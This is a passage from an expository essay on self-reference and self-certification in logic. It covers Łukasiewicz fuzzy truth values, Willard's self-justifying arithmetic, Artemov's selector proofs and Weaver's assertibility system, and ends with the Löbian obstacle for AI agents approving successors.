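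True(⌜φ⌝) ⇔ t,

where t is the constant that is always true. The method that Majkić uses to construct the liar also gives a sentence ρ equivalent to the negation of this formula for ρ itself. The table tries each value.

| Suppose ρ is | True(⌜ρ⌝) ⇔ t | So ρ must be |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | false |
| false | false | true |
| unknown | false | true |
| inconsistent | false | true |

No value works for ρ, so the revenge problem returns. Majkić does not discuss this sentence. The paper defines the robot's possible states of knowledge as assignments that give every sentence a value and obey the rule for "true", so if the language contains ρ, the robot has no possible states of knowledge.

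Removing only the two-valued equivalence sign would not be enough, because the logic's "if ... then" causes the same trouble. "If A, then f", where the constant f is always false, swaps true with false and unknown with inconsistent. A sentence equivalent to "if this sentence is true, then f" would therefore need a value different from its own. If the robot gave up both signs and kept only "and", "or", "not", the quantifiers and "true", added information would never overturn a value, and a construction like Kripke's would supply a fixed point with four values. But Majkić needs both signs, because the robot draws conclusions with "if ... then" and states its ignorance with the equivalence sign. "I do not know whether φ" is the formula "I know φ" ⇔ u, where the constant u is always unknown. Without the equivalence sign, the robot would need another way to report what it does not know, and any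 two-valued replacement it could apply to all its own sentences would need the same test.

The paper also leaves open how the robot would recognise a paradox. Humans are to enter paradoxical sentences at the start, with the value "inconsistent" permanently attached. That may work for the textbook liar, but it cannot work in general. In Kripke's Watergate example, Jones's remark becomes paradoxical only because of what Nixon happens to have said. Another difficulty is that Majkić groups Gödel's sentence with the contradictory formulas and gives it the value "unknown", although it is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic and is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent.

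## Degrees of truth between 0 and 1

Kripke's "undefined" and the two extra values of Majkić's robot each still allow a revenge sentence that fits none of the available values. In the 1920s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz studied a logic in which a truth value can be any number from 0, completely false, to 1, completely true. In this logic, the liar and every finite collection of sentences like it can be given values, and one truth predicate can satisfy the T-scheme for the whole language. Sentences that refer to infinitely many others still cause problems.

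### The rules of Łukasiewicz logic

Let a and b be the values of A and B. The last column takes a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

| Sentence | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a | 0.3 |
| A and B | the smaller of a and b | 0.4 |
| A or B | the larger of a and b | 0.7 |
| A & B (strong "and") | a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.1 |
| if A then B | 1 − a + b, or 1 if that is above 1 | 0.7 |

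The value of "For all x, A(x)" is the greatest number that is less than or equal to all the values of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. The value of "There is an x such that A(x)" is the least number that is greater than or equal to all of them.

"If A then B" has the value 1 exactly when A's value is no greater than B's. An equivalence therefore has the value 1 exactly when both sides have the same value, so the T-scheme requires φ and True(⌜φ⌝) always to have the same value. "If λ then λ" has the value 1 even for the liar sentence λ, whereas it is undefined in Kripke's logic.

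The strong "and" adds the amounts by which its parts fall short of 1. If A falls short by 0.1, A & A falls short by 0.2 and A & A & A by 0.3. A conclusion that uses a premise several times can therefore fall further short of 1 than one that uses it once, so the logic lacks the rule of contraction.

### Solving the paradoxes as equations

The liar sentence is equivalent to its own negation, so its value must satisfy

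v = 1 − v,

which gives v = 1/2. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* credits this solution to Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, the general name for logics with degrees of truth.

Löb's sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A" is usually called a Curry sentence, after the logician Haskell Curry. If A has the value a, the value v of the Curry sentence κ satisfies v = 1 − v + a, so v = (1 + a)/2. When A is completely false, κ has the value 1/2. In that case, "if κ, then if κ then A" has the value 1, but "if κ then A" has only the value 1/2. The paradoxical argument for A fails where it uses contraction to infer the second of these sentences from the first.

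Self-reference can also be indirect, through a second speaker. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Max says that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes says that Max's claim is not true. If x is the truth value of Max's claim and y is the truth value of Agnes's, then x = y and y = 1 − x, so both values are 1/2. If each instead says that the other's claim is not true, any two values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 satisfy the equations, so there are infinitely many solutions, with no reason to prefer one.

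In *Computation of Fuzzy Truth Values for The Liar and Related Self-Referential Systems*, Kehagias and Ezerides treat larger groups of self-referential sentences as systems of equations. If the sentences use only "not" and the ordinary "and" and "or", giving every sentence the value 1/2 always solves the equations, because each of these operations returns 1/2 when all its inputs are 1/2.

No finite set of evenly spaced values would be enough. Consider the sentence "if this sentence is true, then if it is true, 0 = 1". Its truth value v must satisfy v = 2 − 2v, so v is 2/3, which is missing from a logic with only the values 0, 1/2 and 1. With the condition stated n times, the solution is n/(n + 1), which is missing from the logic with the n + 1 values 0, 1/n, 2/n, ..., 1. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, traces this family of paradoxes to the logician Moh Shaw-Kwei and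 shows that each of these finite logics accepts a weak form of contraction that is enough to bring back a contradiction.

### Fixed points and continuity

In 1969 the mathematician F. William Lawvere found a single pattern behind Russell's paradox, Tarski's theorem and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (Yanofsky, 2003) restates it with ordinary sets and functions. The argument applies to sentences as follows.

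1. Number the formulas that have one open place. Let f(s, t) be the truth value of formula number t when it is applied to the code of formula number s.
2. Let α be an operation on truth values, such as negation, and define g(s) = α(f(s, s)).
3. Suppose that some formula, number t₀, expresses g. Then f(s, t₀) = g(s) for every s.
4. Put t₀ in place of s. Then f(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = α(f(t₀, t₀)).
5. So α returns the value f(t₀, t₀) unchanged. This value is a fixed point of α.

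A language that has substitution, its own truth predicate and a connective for α can express g. If α has no fixed point, g leads to a contradiction. Classical negation has no fixed point because it swaps 0 and 1, so the liar is paradoxical in a two-valued language.

Every set with at least two values has some operation without a fixed point. Adding truth values therefore helps avoid the paradox only if the language cannot express every operation on them. Yanofsky points out that requiring operations to preserve some structure on the values leaves far fewer of them. Kripke's connectives preserve an order, since added information never overturns a value. Łukasiewicz's connectives preserve closeness. They are all continuous (Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera 2021, *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*), so a small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the result.

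Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, an input that equals its output. The function's graph in the unit square starts at the left edge on or above the diagonal where output equals input, and ends at the right edge on or below it. Because the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal, and it does so at a fixed point. L. E. J. Brouwer proved the corresponding theorem for continuous functions that turn a list of n such numbers into another. His theorem guarantees consistent truth values for any finite group of sentences that refer to one another, if continuous operations determine those values.

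### Statements about exact scores

Let θ be the sentence "this sentence has a value below 0.5", where the statement about its value is meant to be either completely true or completely false.

| Suppose the value of θ is | Then "θ has a value below 0.5" is | So the value of θ must be |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | true | 1 |
| 0.5 or above | false | 0 |

Neither row is consistent, because the operation behind θ jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 and so maps no value to itself. The sentence "this sentence has a value below 1" fails in the same way, so the agent cannot have a sharp predicate for "not completely true" either. An agent that scores its own sentences on this scale therefore cannot state, in the same language, exactly which sentences score below a threshold. A program also cannot decide, for every sentence, whether its score is below 0.5. If one could, arithmetic would have a formula for "has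 a value below 0.5", and the diagonal lemma would produce θ. A similar sentence causes a problem for agents that assign probabilities to their own sentences.

The logic can still approximate "has the value 0" with the operation max(0, 1 − kv), and the approximation gets closer as k grows. The sentence that applies this operation to its own truth value v has the value 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for k = 1 and 0.01 for k = 99. In the comments on the blog post *Infinitesimally False*, which defends this approach, a reader objects that "this sentence has truth value 0" is still paradoxical. The reply accepts that the logic can handle only continuous operations and calls this a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories require.

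### Adding the T-scheme to arithmetic

Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, showed that Peano arithmetic in this logic collapses into classical Peano arithmetic. Sentences of pure arithmetic have only the values 0 and 1, and intermediate values can appear only when the language has further vocabulary, such as "true".

Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, proved that one can consistently add a truth predicate that satisfies the T-scheme for all sentences, including those that contain the predicate. Clemens (2008) outlines the proof in the *Minutes* of a University of Connecticut logic seminar.

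1. Choose finitely many sentences ψ₁, ..., ψₙ for which the T-scheme is to hold. Keep the standard numbers, give each True(⌜ψᵢ⌝) a trial value xᵢ, and let True have the value 0 for every other code.
2. Calculate the values of ψ₁, ..., ψₙ from the trial values.
3. This calculation is continuous, even for sentences with quantifiers. If "true" occurs m times in a sentence, changing every trial value by at most ε changes the sentence's value by at most mε.
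4. By Brouwer's theorem, some list of trial values comes back unchanged. With these values, each ψᵢ agrees with True(⌜ψᵢ⌝).
5. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many instances of the T-scheme, and any finite number of them can hold together. So there is no such proof.

The same argument shows that the theory proves no false sentence of arithmetic, since the models in step 4 contain only the standard numbers. But the values may have to change whenever the list of sentences grows. Restall's other result shows that no single assignment over the standard numbers works for all sentences.

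### A sentence without a value

The sentence that causes the trouble applies the strong "and" to itself repeatedly. Write Rⁿ for n copies of R joined by &. The diagonal lemma lets us choose R so that it is equivalent to

there is an n ≥ 1 such that Rⁿ is not true.

Suppose that R has the value 1. Then every Rⁿ has the value 1, so "Rⁿ is not true" has the value 0 for every n, and R has the value 0. Suppose instead that R has the value 1 − δ, where δ is greater than 0. Each further copy of R lowers the value by δ until it reaches 0, so Rⁿ has the value 0 once n is at least 1/δ. Then "Rⁿ is not true" has the value 1 for that n, and so does R. Both suppositions lead to a contradiction, so R has no value over the standard numbers.

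Putting an upper limit N on n makes the equation solvable.

| Upper limit N | Value of R | Value of Rᴺ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| none | no solution | no solution |

When the limit N is 1, R is the liar sentence. As N rises, the value of R approaches 1, but R cannot have the value 1. Without a limit, R depends on the truth values of infinitely many sentences, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply.

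In a non-standard model, R has the value 1, because any smaller value would still bring Rⁿ down to 0 for some ordinary n. Rⁿ is therefore completely true for every ordinary n, and only the extra numbers can make "there is an n such that Rⁿ is not true" hold. This makes the theory ω-inconsistent. McGee's theorem showed the same for the classical theory FS.

Restall's argument compares truth values in models. Bacon instead derives R within the theory, assuming a general rule for the truth of conditionals in addition to the T-scheme.

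1. By the definition of R: if R, then there is an n such that Rⁿ implies 0 = 1.
2. Move "there is" to the front: there is an n such that, if R, then Rⁿ implies 0 = 1.
3. "If R, then Rⁿ implies 0 = 1" is equivalent to "Rⁿ⁺¹ implies 0 = 1". So there is an n such that Rⁿ⁺¹ is not true.
4. That gives R, which no longer depends on any assumption. The theory therefore also proves R & R, R & R & R and so on.

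Bacon identifies step 2 as the distinctive assumption. Step 2 relies on the rule that "if A, then there is an n such that B(n)" implies "there is an n such that, if A, then B(n)". Suppose that A has the value 1/2 and B(n) has the value 1/2 − 1/(n + 2). The values of B(n) get arbitrarily close to 1/2 without reaching it. With Łukasiewicz's conditional, the values of "if A, then B(n)" therefore get arbitrarily close to 1, so both sentences in the rule have the value 1. The rule thus depends on the same continuity that solves the liar.

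Bacon describes two weaker logics that do not prove the rule, but does not claim that either can support a truth predicate over the standard numbers. For one of them, the model that refutes the rule uses a discontinuous conditional: when the antecedent has value a and the consequent has a lower value b, the conditional has value b. The Curry sentence for 0 = 1 then has no consistent value, because if its value were 0 it would have to be 1, and if its value were above 0 it would have to be 0. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-models*, reinterpret the quantifiers in Łukasiewicz's own models by treating "for all" as an infinitely long strong "and". They prove that the resulting models still cannot contain a truth predicate that always agrees with the sentences it describes.

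### General laws of truth

The T-scheme implies, for each sentence φ, that "not φ" is true if and only if φ is not true. Similar facts hold for the other connectives. Hájek and colleagues proved that adding these facts as general laws about all sentences produces a contradiction. The sentence R can be used to derive it if induction covers formulas that contain "true".

1. The general laws imply that Rⁿ⁺¹ is true to the same degree as "Rⁿ is true & R is true", for every n in the model.
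2. R has the value 1, so adding another copy makes no difference. Rⁿ⁺¹ is true to the same degree as Rⁿ.
3. R¹ has the value 1, so by induction every Rⁿ is completely true, including those for non-standard n.
4. Then no Rⁿ fails to be true, and R has the value 0. This contradicts step 2.

The agent can thus prove for each sentence that truth respects negation, but it cannot add the general principle. In *Truth without Standard Models*, Barrio and Da Re count this among the reasons for rejecting ω-inconsistent theories. They also object that "true" must apply to non-standard numbers, which do not code any sentence, and that the theory cannot describe its own syntax correctly if it excludes the standard numbers. A theory meant to add truth to arithmetic would then no longer be about the standard numbers.

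The logician Shunsuke Yatabe gives these objections less weight. He connects ω-inconsistency with co-induction, a method computer scientists use to define infinite objects such as endless streams of data, and argues that rejecting ω-inconsistent theories of truth means rejecting this method. Barrio and Da Re answer with a counterexample. Let A be equivalent to the claim that A is true, that "A is true" is true, and so on without end. This is a co-inductive version of the truth-teller, yet the standard numbers can satisfy it. Co-induction alone therefore does not require non-standard numbers, so accepting it gives no reason to accept ω-inconsistency.

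*Infinitesimally False* tries to rescue the approach by allowing truth values to include infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. It also lets quantifiers range only up to an infinitely large number N. As with a finite limit, R then has the value 1 − 1/(N + 1), which is now infinitely close to 1. This solves the equation for R, but the post doesn't prove that the whole theory is consistent. It also acknowledges that limiting the quantifiers may change arithmetic, and that the result may be only a series of theories, each able to express truth for the smaller ones, which would bring back Tarski's levels.

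### Degrees of truth and probabilities

A score of 0.5 can mean that a sentence is half true, or that an agent is unsure whether it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* distinguishes the two because a compound sentence's degree of truth can be calculated from the degrees of its parts, while its probability can't be calculated from the probabilities of its parts alone.

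Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and let H be "the coin shows heads". H and "not H" each have probability 1/2, yet "H and H" has probability 1/2 while "H and not H" has probability 0. If H instead had degree of truth 1/2, the ordinary "and" would give both compounds the value 1/2, and the strong "and" would give both the value 0.

Degrees of truth suit vague sentences such as "this box is small", which may fit only partly even when the facts are fully known. They do not express uncertainty about arithmetic. By Restall's result, the claim that a distant digit of π is not a 7 has a degree of truth of 0 or 1, however unsure an agent is about that digit.

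The logic also does not determine what degree an agent should assign to a simple sentence. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) quotes Hájek's remark that mathematical fuzzy logic is about sound inference, not about assigning particular degrees to particular sentences.

### How much the agent can certify

An agent that reasons with this truth predicate has the first strength of self-certification. After proving any φ, including those that contain True, it can also prove True(⌜φ⌝). It also has "if φ is true, then φ" for every φ. Montague's theorem rules out this combination in classical logic, but the proof relies on inferring "not N" from "N implies not N". That step fails in Łukasiewicz logic because, when N has the value 1/2, "N implies not N" has the value 1 but "not N" has only the value 1/2.

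The promise "if I output φ, then φ", by contrast, is about proofs. For arithmetical φ, both parts of the promise are sentences of arithmetic and behave classically, so Gödel's and Löb's proofs still apply. A consistent agent that uses a standard proof system for this logic therefore cannot prove "I never print 0 = 1", so it lacks the second strength.

The agent also cannot prove "everything I output is true", because that would again yield its consistency. With Bacon's additional rules, the agent even refutes this sentence, because it proves R and that it outputs every Rⁿ, and concludes from R that some Rⁿ is not true.

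## Systems that vouch for themselves by giving something up, from 1993

From 1993 on, the computer scientist Dan Willard worked on consistency rather than truth. He weakened the agent's arithmetic enough that it could include a statement of its own consistency without becoming inconsistent.

### Willard's arithmetic without multiplication

The diagonal lemma makes it easy to add to a theory A an axiom that amounts to "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from A together with this sentence". Most theories become inconsistent when this axiom is added. Peano arithmetic with such an axiom, for example, proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Willard (2013), in *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, therefore calls a system self-justifying only if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent.

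An operation is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that the operation always has a result. Willard's language has signs for addition, subtraction and division, but none for multiplication. It expresses "x times y is z" as a relation, using division that rounds down. For x and y above 0, the relation holds if z ÷ x = y and (z − 1) ÷ x is less than y. For example, 3 times 4 is 12 because 12 ÷ 3 = 4, while 11 ÷ 3 rounds down to 3. The system can check any particular product and prove that the order of the factors makes no difference, but it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

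Willard's construction works for any theory A with true axioms. If A is Peano arithmetic, the new system has four groups of axioms:

- Axioms for 0, 1, addition and doubling.
- A finite list of Π₁ axioms that is enough to prove every true sentence with only bounded quantifiers.
- For each Π₁ sentence φ, the axiom "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ".
- The axiom "no Π₁ sentence and its negation both have proofs from these axioms, including this one".

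The third group supplies every Π₁ theorem of Peano arithmetic, restated without a multiplication sign. When φ is 0 = 1, it also gives the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. An agent that reasons in this system therefore vouches for Peano arithmetic, even though it cannot prove that every two numbers have a product.

The fourth group covers only a restricted kind of proof, the semantic tableau. To prove ψ, a tableau starts from "not ψ" and breaks sentences into their parts along a branching tree. It succeeds when every branch contains a contradiction. Tableaux prove the same theorems as ordinary proofs, but they lack modus ponens, the rule for deriving ψ from φ and φ → ψ, so they can be much longer.

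Gödel's argument fails here because it needs large numbers. The derivability conditions require a theory to prove that it can always build longer proofs out of shorter ones. If two proofs are strings of digits, writing one after the other gives a number about as large as their product, and Willard's system cannot prove that this number exists. Willard illustrates the problem by comparing doubling with squaring. Starting from 2, doubling ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 1,025. A short proof that uses squaring can therefore establish that there is a number large enough to code that proof, but doubling gives a number with only about one digit for each step of the proof, which is too few.

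Slow growth also makes the fourth axiom safe. If the axiom were false, there would be a smallest pair of proofs that violates it. Roughly speaking, a tableau of that size can reach only numbers smaller than itself, and the axiom still holds for those numbers. All the axioms are therefore true of the numbers the tableau can reach, so the contradiction cannot arise.

### How little brings Gödel's theorem back

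| Provably total operations | Proofs that the consistency statement covers | Can a consistent system prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| none, not even "the next number" | ordinary proofs | yes, in some systems |
| the next number | ordinary proofs | no, in natural systems |
| the next number and addition | tableaux that may use Π₁ and Σ₁ lemmas | yes, in some systems |
| the next number and addition | tableaux that may use Π₂ and Σ₂ lemmas | no, in most systems |
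| the next number, addition and multiplication | tableaux without lemmas | no, in most systems |

The second row comes mainly from the logicians Pavel Pudlák and Robert Solovay. A consistent theory that uses modus ponens cannot prove its own consistency if it proves that every number has a next one and that addition and multiplication, as relations, obey their usual laws.

A lemma is a sentence that a proof establishes once and then reuses. Π₂ lemmas cause trouble because they can state that an operation is total. Suppose the system has proved that multiplying a number by 4 always gives a result. Applying this lemma twice proves the same for multiplying by 16, applying that lemma twice proves it for 256, and so on. After n lemmas the system has reached multiplication by 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which restores the growth it was supposed to lack.

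In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem*, Willard (2020) found an even smaller change with the same effect. Tableaux already prove every sentence of the form "φ or not φ". Letting a tableau use these sentences as axioms yields no new theorems, yet it makes Willard's system inconsistent. To prove ψ, one can write "φ or not φ" below "not ψ" and split the tableau into two branches. A proof of φ → ψ closes the branch with φ, and a proof of φ closes the branch with "not φ". The whole tableau is about as long as the two proofs together, so the system has in effect regained modus ponens.

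Within these limits, an agent that has proved a Π₁ or Σ₁ sentence knows that looking for a proof of its negation is pointless. An extended version of the system also proves "if I have a proof of φ, then φ" for every Σ₁ sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove this only when it already proves φ.

No such system can prove, for every Π₁ sentence, that the sentence is true if the system has a proof of it. It can prove something weaker. For Goldbach's conjecture, which is a Π₁ sentence, it can prove that if it has a proof of the conjecture, then the conjecture holds for every number that is below the square root of some number. This covers all numbers, because every number has a square, but the system can't prove that every number has a square, so it can't show that all numbers are covered.

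Willard argues that engineers may not need what the system lacks, a proof that ordinary multiplication always has a result. Squaring 2 three hundred times in a row would produce a number with more binary digits than the observable universe has atoms. The system can still prove that multiplication with rounding, as computers perform it, always has a result. It can also prove this for two operations that separately return the left and right halves of a product.

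A more serious limitation is that the agent asserts its own consistency only because its designers made that statement an axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is Willard's proof that the system is consistent if A is. Peano arithmetic can also prove this, but when A is Peano arithmetic itself, it cannot prove that A is consistent.

### Artemov: one statement for each derivation

The logician Sergei Artemov leaves Peano arithmetic unchanged and questions whether Gödel's sentence expresses consistency. He first argued this in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". The usual consistency sentence, Con, is "for all x, C(x)". In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), Artemov argues that Hilbert, who made consistency proofs the goal of his programme for the foundations of mathematics, treated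 consistency as the series C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation. Artemov asks for something stronger, which he calls a selector proof. It consists of a program s that turns each number n into a proof of C(n), and one proof in Peano arithmetic that the program always succeeds. Given a derivation D, the program finds a finite part of Peano arithmetic that contains all the axioms D uses, writes out Peano arithmetic's proof that this part is consistent, and concludes that D does not end in 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this works for every D:

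for all x, s(x) is a proof of C(x).

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* extends the method to ZF (a standard set of axioms for set theory) and to other theories that can prove their finite parts consistent. The result cannot be turned into the single sentence that Gödel's theorem makes unprovable, but for a particular n, the agent can check the proof s(n) and then assert C(n).

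In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) accepts that he has proved something other than Con, the sentence that Gödel's theorem is about, but argues that Con is the wrong sentence. In Peano arithmetic, "for all x" cannot be restricted to the ordinary numbers. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it has a non-standard model in which some extra number counts as the code of a proof of 0 = 1. No finite list of formulas corresponds to that number, so it does not make Peano arithmetic inconsistent. Artemov concludes that Con is a stronger statement than consistency, and that it is a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from the unprovability of Con that consistency is unprovable.

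He adds that logicians already accept selector proofs elsewhere. They say that Peano arithmetic proves complete induction, the principle that if a number has a property whenever all smaller numbers have it, then every number has it. This principle has one instance for each formula, and the textbook proof gives a method for proving each one. The comparison is imperfect because no single sentence of arithmetic covers all the instances of complete induction, whereas Con covers every C(n).

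A much simpler selector also works. Given x, it checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x does not, the selector outputs the calculation that shows this. If x does, the selector extends that proof to a proof of C(x), since a contradiction implies everything. Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds. The same method works for Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", a theory that proves its own inconsistency.

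The simple selector is an instance of a general result in *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025). A theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". This condition holds trivially when W is T. The result also implies that Peano arithmetic (PA) has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA), the theory that adds to PA the statement that PA is consistent.

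A selector proof is therefore not evidence of consistency by itself. Artemov's answer to a related worry, that an inconsistent theory proves anything, applies here too. He holds that we are persuaded by the informal mathematical argument, and that this argument would fail for an inconsistent theory. Formalising it in Peano arithmetic only confirms that it used no outside assumptions. *Properties of Selector Proofs* also cautions that the selectors its method produces may not count as informal arguments in Artemov's sense.

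This defence is reasonable for a mathematician, who can judge the informal argument as well as its formal version. It is less useful to an agent that has to rely on the sentences it prints. Anyone who has a derivation can check whether its last line is 0 = 1. The agent can state in advance only that, for each derivation, it will be able to prove that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1. That would also be true of an inconsistent agent, which can prove anything. Artemov stresses that selector proofs add no theorems to Peano arithmetic, so his claim that they remove a barrier to self-verifying AI depends on the informal argument.

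### Weaver: assertible, meaningful and true

Nik Weaver's work on assertibility starts from the danger of axioms like Willard's. In *Intuitionism and the Liar Paradox*, Weaver (2010) argues that we may add a principle affirming that the principles we have already adopted are reliable, but not one affirming the reliability of a system that includes itself. He applies this to informal mathematical proof, which no formal system captures completely. Justifying "if φ is provable, then φ" would require assuming that all proofs are reliable, including those that use this principle. Weaver therefore gives up the principle and keeps its converse, "if φ, then φ is provable".

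In 2010 he proposed to identify truth with provability in this informal sense. His two papers of 2025 restore a separate truth predicate, and use the notions "meaningful" and "assertible" to control it. Write T(φ), M(φ) and A(φ) for "φ is true", "φ is meaningful" and "φ is assertible". Weaver (2025), in *A Formal System for Reasoning About Assertibility, Truth, and Meaningfulness*, sets out a small system called ATM. It has no numbers or quantifiers, only names for sentences, and a sentence may contain its own name. These are its main axioms:

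- Every grounded sentence is meaningful. The sentence 0 = 1 is grounded, and so is every sentence of the form M(φ) or A(φ). T(φ) is grounded if φ is, and a compound sentence is grounded if its parts are.
- A compound sentence is meaningful if and only if all its parts are.
- If φ is assertible, then φ is meaningful.
- If φ and φ → ψ are assertible, then ψ is assertible.
- If φ is meaningful, then "if φ, then A(φ)" is assertible.
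- If φ is meaningful, then "T(φ) if and only if φ" is assertible.
- If φ is not meaningful, then "not T(φ)" is assertible.

Because the last three axioms use the word "assertible", they can refer to a possibly meaningless sentence without containing it. A rule of inference lets the agent conclude φ once it has proved A(φ), but there is no axiom "if A(φ), then φ". Because the logic is intuitionistic, the agent also cannot infer φ from "not not φ".

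The liar sentence λ is "not T(λ)". ATM reasons about it as follows.

1. Suppose that λ is meaningful. Then "T(λ) if and only if λ" is assertible. Since λ is "not T(λ)", a contradiction is assertible, and so is 0 = 1.
2. Suppose that λ is not meaningful. Then "not T(λ)" is assertible. That is λ itself, so λ is assertible and hence meaningful, which contradicts the supposition.
3. ATM therefore proves that λ is not not meaningful, and that if λ is meaningful, then 0 = 1 is assertible.

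In classical logic, the double negation would cancel. Then λ would be meaningful, 0 = 1 would be assertible, and the rule of inference would yield 0 = 1. In intuitionistic logic, the double negation does not cancel, so the derivation fails at its first step.

The drawback is an awkward theorem. If 0 = 1 were not assertible, then by step 1 λ would not be meaningful, which step 2 rules out. So ATM refutes the sentence "0 = 1 is not assertible", which fits Weaver's refusal to rule out a compelling proof of a falsehood. An agent that reasons in ATM therefore rejects the statement that its own standard of assertion excludes 0 = 1, which goes further than leaving the standard's reliability open.

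### The consistency proof and its certificates

To prove ATM consistent, Weaver constructs a set F of sentences that the system cannot prove. F starts with 0 = 1. A conjunction enters F if one of its parts is in F, and a disjunction enters if both parts are. T(φ) enters if φ is in F. An implication enters if its conclusion is in F and its premise is not. After these additions, a new level adds A(φ) for every φ already in F, and both M(φ) and A(φ) for every ungrounded φ. The process repeats indefinitely, and no sentence leaves F.

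Weaver checks that no axiom enters F and that the rules of inference never lead from sentences outside F to a sentence inside it. Every theorem therefore lies outside F, so 0 = 1, which is in F, is not a theorem. Sentences enter F in levels. "0 = 1 is not assertible" abbreviates "if A(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", which enters at the starting level because A(0 = 1) is not yet in F. A(0 = 1) enters at the next level. Since both sentences are in F, ATM proves neither that 0 = 1 is assertible nor that it is not.

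The construction also shows that every theorem of ATM is grounded. For each theorem φ, ATM then proves that φ is meaningful, assertible and true, so an agent that reasons in ATM can certify each of its outputs. ATM also has "if φ is true, then φ" for every grounded φ. Montague's theorem does not apply because its proof needs that conditional for the liar sentence, which is ungrounded. ATM cannot express "everything I output is true" because it has no quantifiers.

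Peano arithmetic with an assertibility predicate A has quantifiers, and Weaver reports that it proves that its own consistency is assertible. By Gödel's theorem it cannot prove the consistency statement itself, so it cannot have the rule that infers φ from A(φ), the statement that φ is assertible. An agent using this system can print "it is assertible that I never print 0 = 1", but not "I never print 0 = 1".

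### Revenge against "meaningful"

The obvious revenge sentence is ρ, "if ρ is meaningful, then ρ is not true". If ρ is meaningful, ATM can show that this is assertible, which reduces ρ to "ρ is not true", and the T-scheme again makes 0 = 1 assertible. If ρ is not meaningful, then "ρ is not true" is assertible, and so is the weaker conditional ρ, which makes ρ meaningful. The result is therefore the same as for the liar, and no contradiction follows. Weaver's consistency proof holds whichever sentences of the language the names stand for, so it covers every revenge sentence that "true", "meaningful" and "assertible" can express in ATM.

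Weaver's explanation, already in the 2010 paper, is that a revenge paradox has to be built from a definite verdict on the liar, and he gives none. The agent cannot call the liar meaningful. It also cannot call the liar meaningless, or say that it is neither meaningful nor meaningless, because both descriptions imply that the liar is not meaningful, which ATM refutes. If its designers ask which sentences it cannot vouch for, the agent cannot include the liar in its answer.

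The paradox would return if a predicate sharply divided all sentences into those that obey the T-scheme and those that don't, and Weaver denies that "meaningful" has such a sharp boundary. But his consistency proof draws a sharp line by treating every sentence of ATM as either in F or not. ATM has no word for F, and adding one would create new sentences, so Weaver would have to construct a new F to cover them. What ATM rejects can therefore be described exactly only in a richer language, just as truth for one of Tarski's languages is defined in the next.

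## Agents that rely on their own proofs, from 2011

An agent that acts on its own proofs may need assurance about proofs it has not yet found, even if it is consistent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the long-term safety of AI, raised this problem in a 2011 talk on open questions in the field. Two years later, he and Marcello Herreshoff treated it formally in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Agents "tile" if each can approve a successor built on the same plan, so that the design repeats like identical tiles on a floor.

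### Why approving a successor requires proof reflection

Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam and has one goal, G, which is that the valley below stays dry. It reasons in a theory T and takes an action only after proving that the action leads to G. One possible action is to build a faster successor and hand over the gates. The agent cannot list everything the successor will do, and if it could, it would have little need for the successor. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds.

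1. The parent carries out an action b only if T proves b → G, "if b happens, then G".
2. The proposed successor follows the same rule and uses the same theory T.
3. The parent can read the successor's program. So T proves that whenever the successor takes an action b, □(b → G) holds.
4. To approve the successor, the parent must prove something else: whenever the successor takes an action b, G holds.
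5. The direct way from step 3 to step 4 is the promise □(b → G) → (b → G), for every action b that the successor might take. This is proof reflection.
6. By Löb's theorem, T proves the promise for a particular b only if T already proves b → G. If T proved it for every b, T would prove that every action is good, including opening all the gates in a storm, and the rule in step 1 would permit anything.

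The Löbian obstacle is that the agent needs the second strength of self-certification, at least for sentences of the form b → G. A consistent theory provides it only for sentences the theory already proves, and the agent doesn't need it for those.

The obstacle doesn't affect proofs that the parent has seen. If the successor sends a finished proof of b → G, the parent can check it and accept b → G. The obstacle arises when the parent must approve the successor before those proofs exist, perhaps because the parent won't be there to check them later. It also arises when an agent keeps running, since its future self will act on proofs that the agent hasn't found yet.

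### Successors with weaker theories

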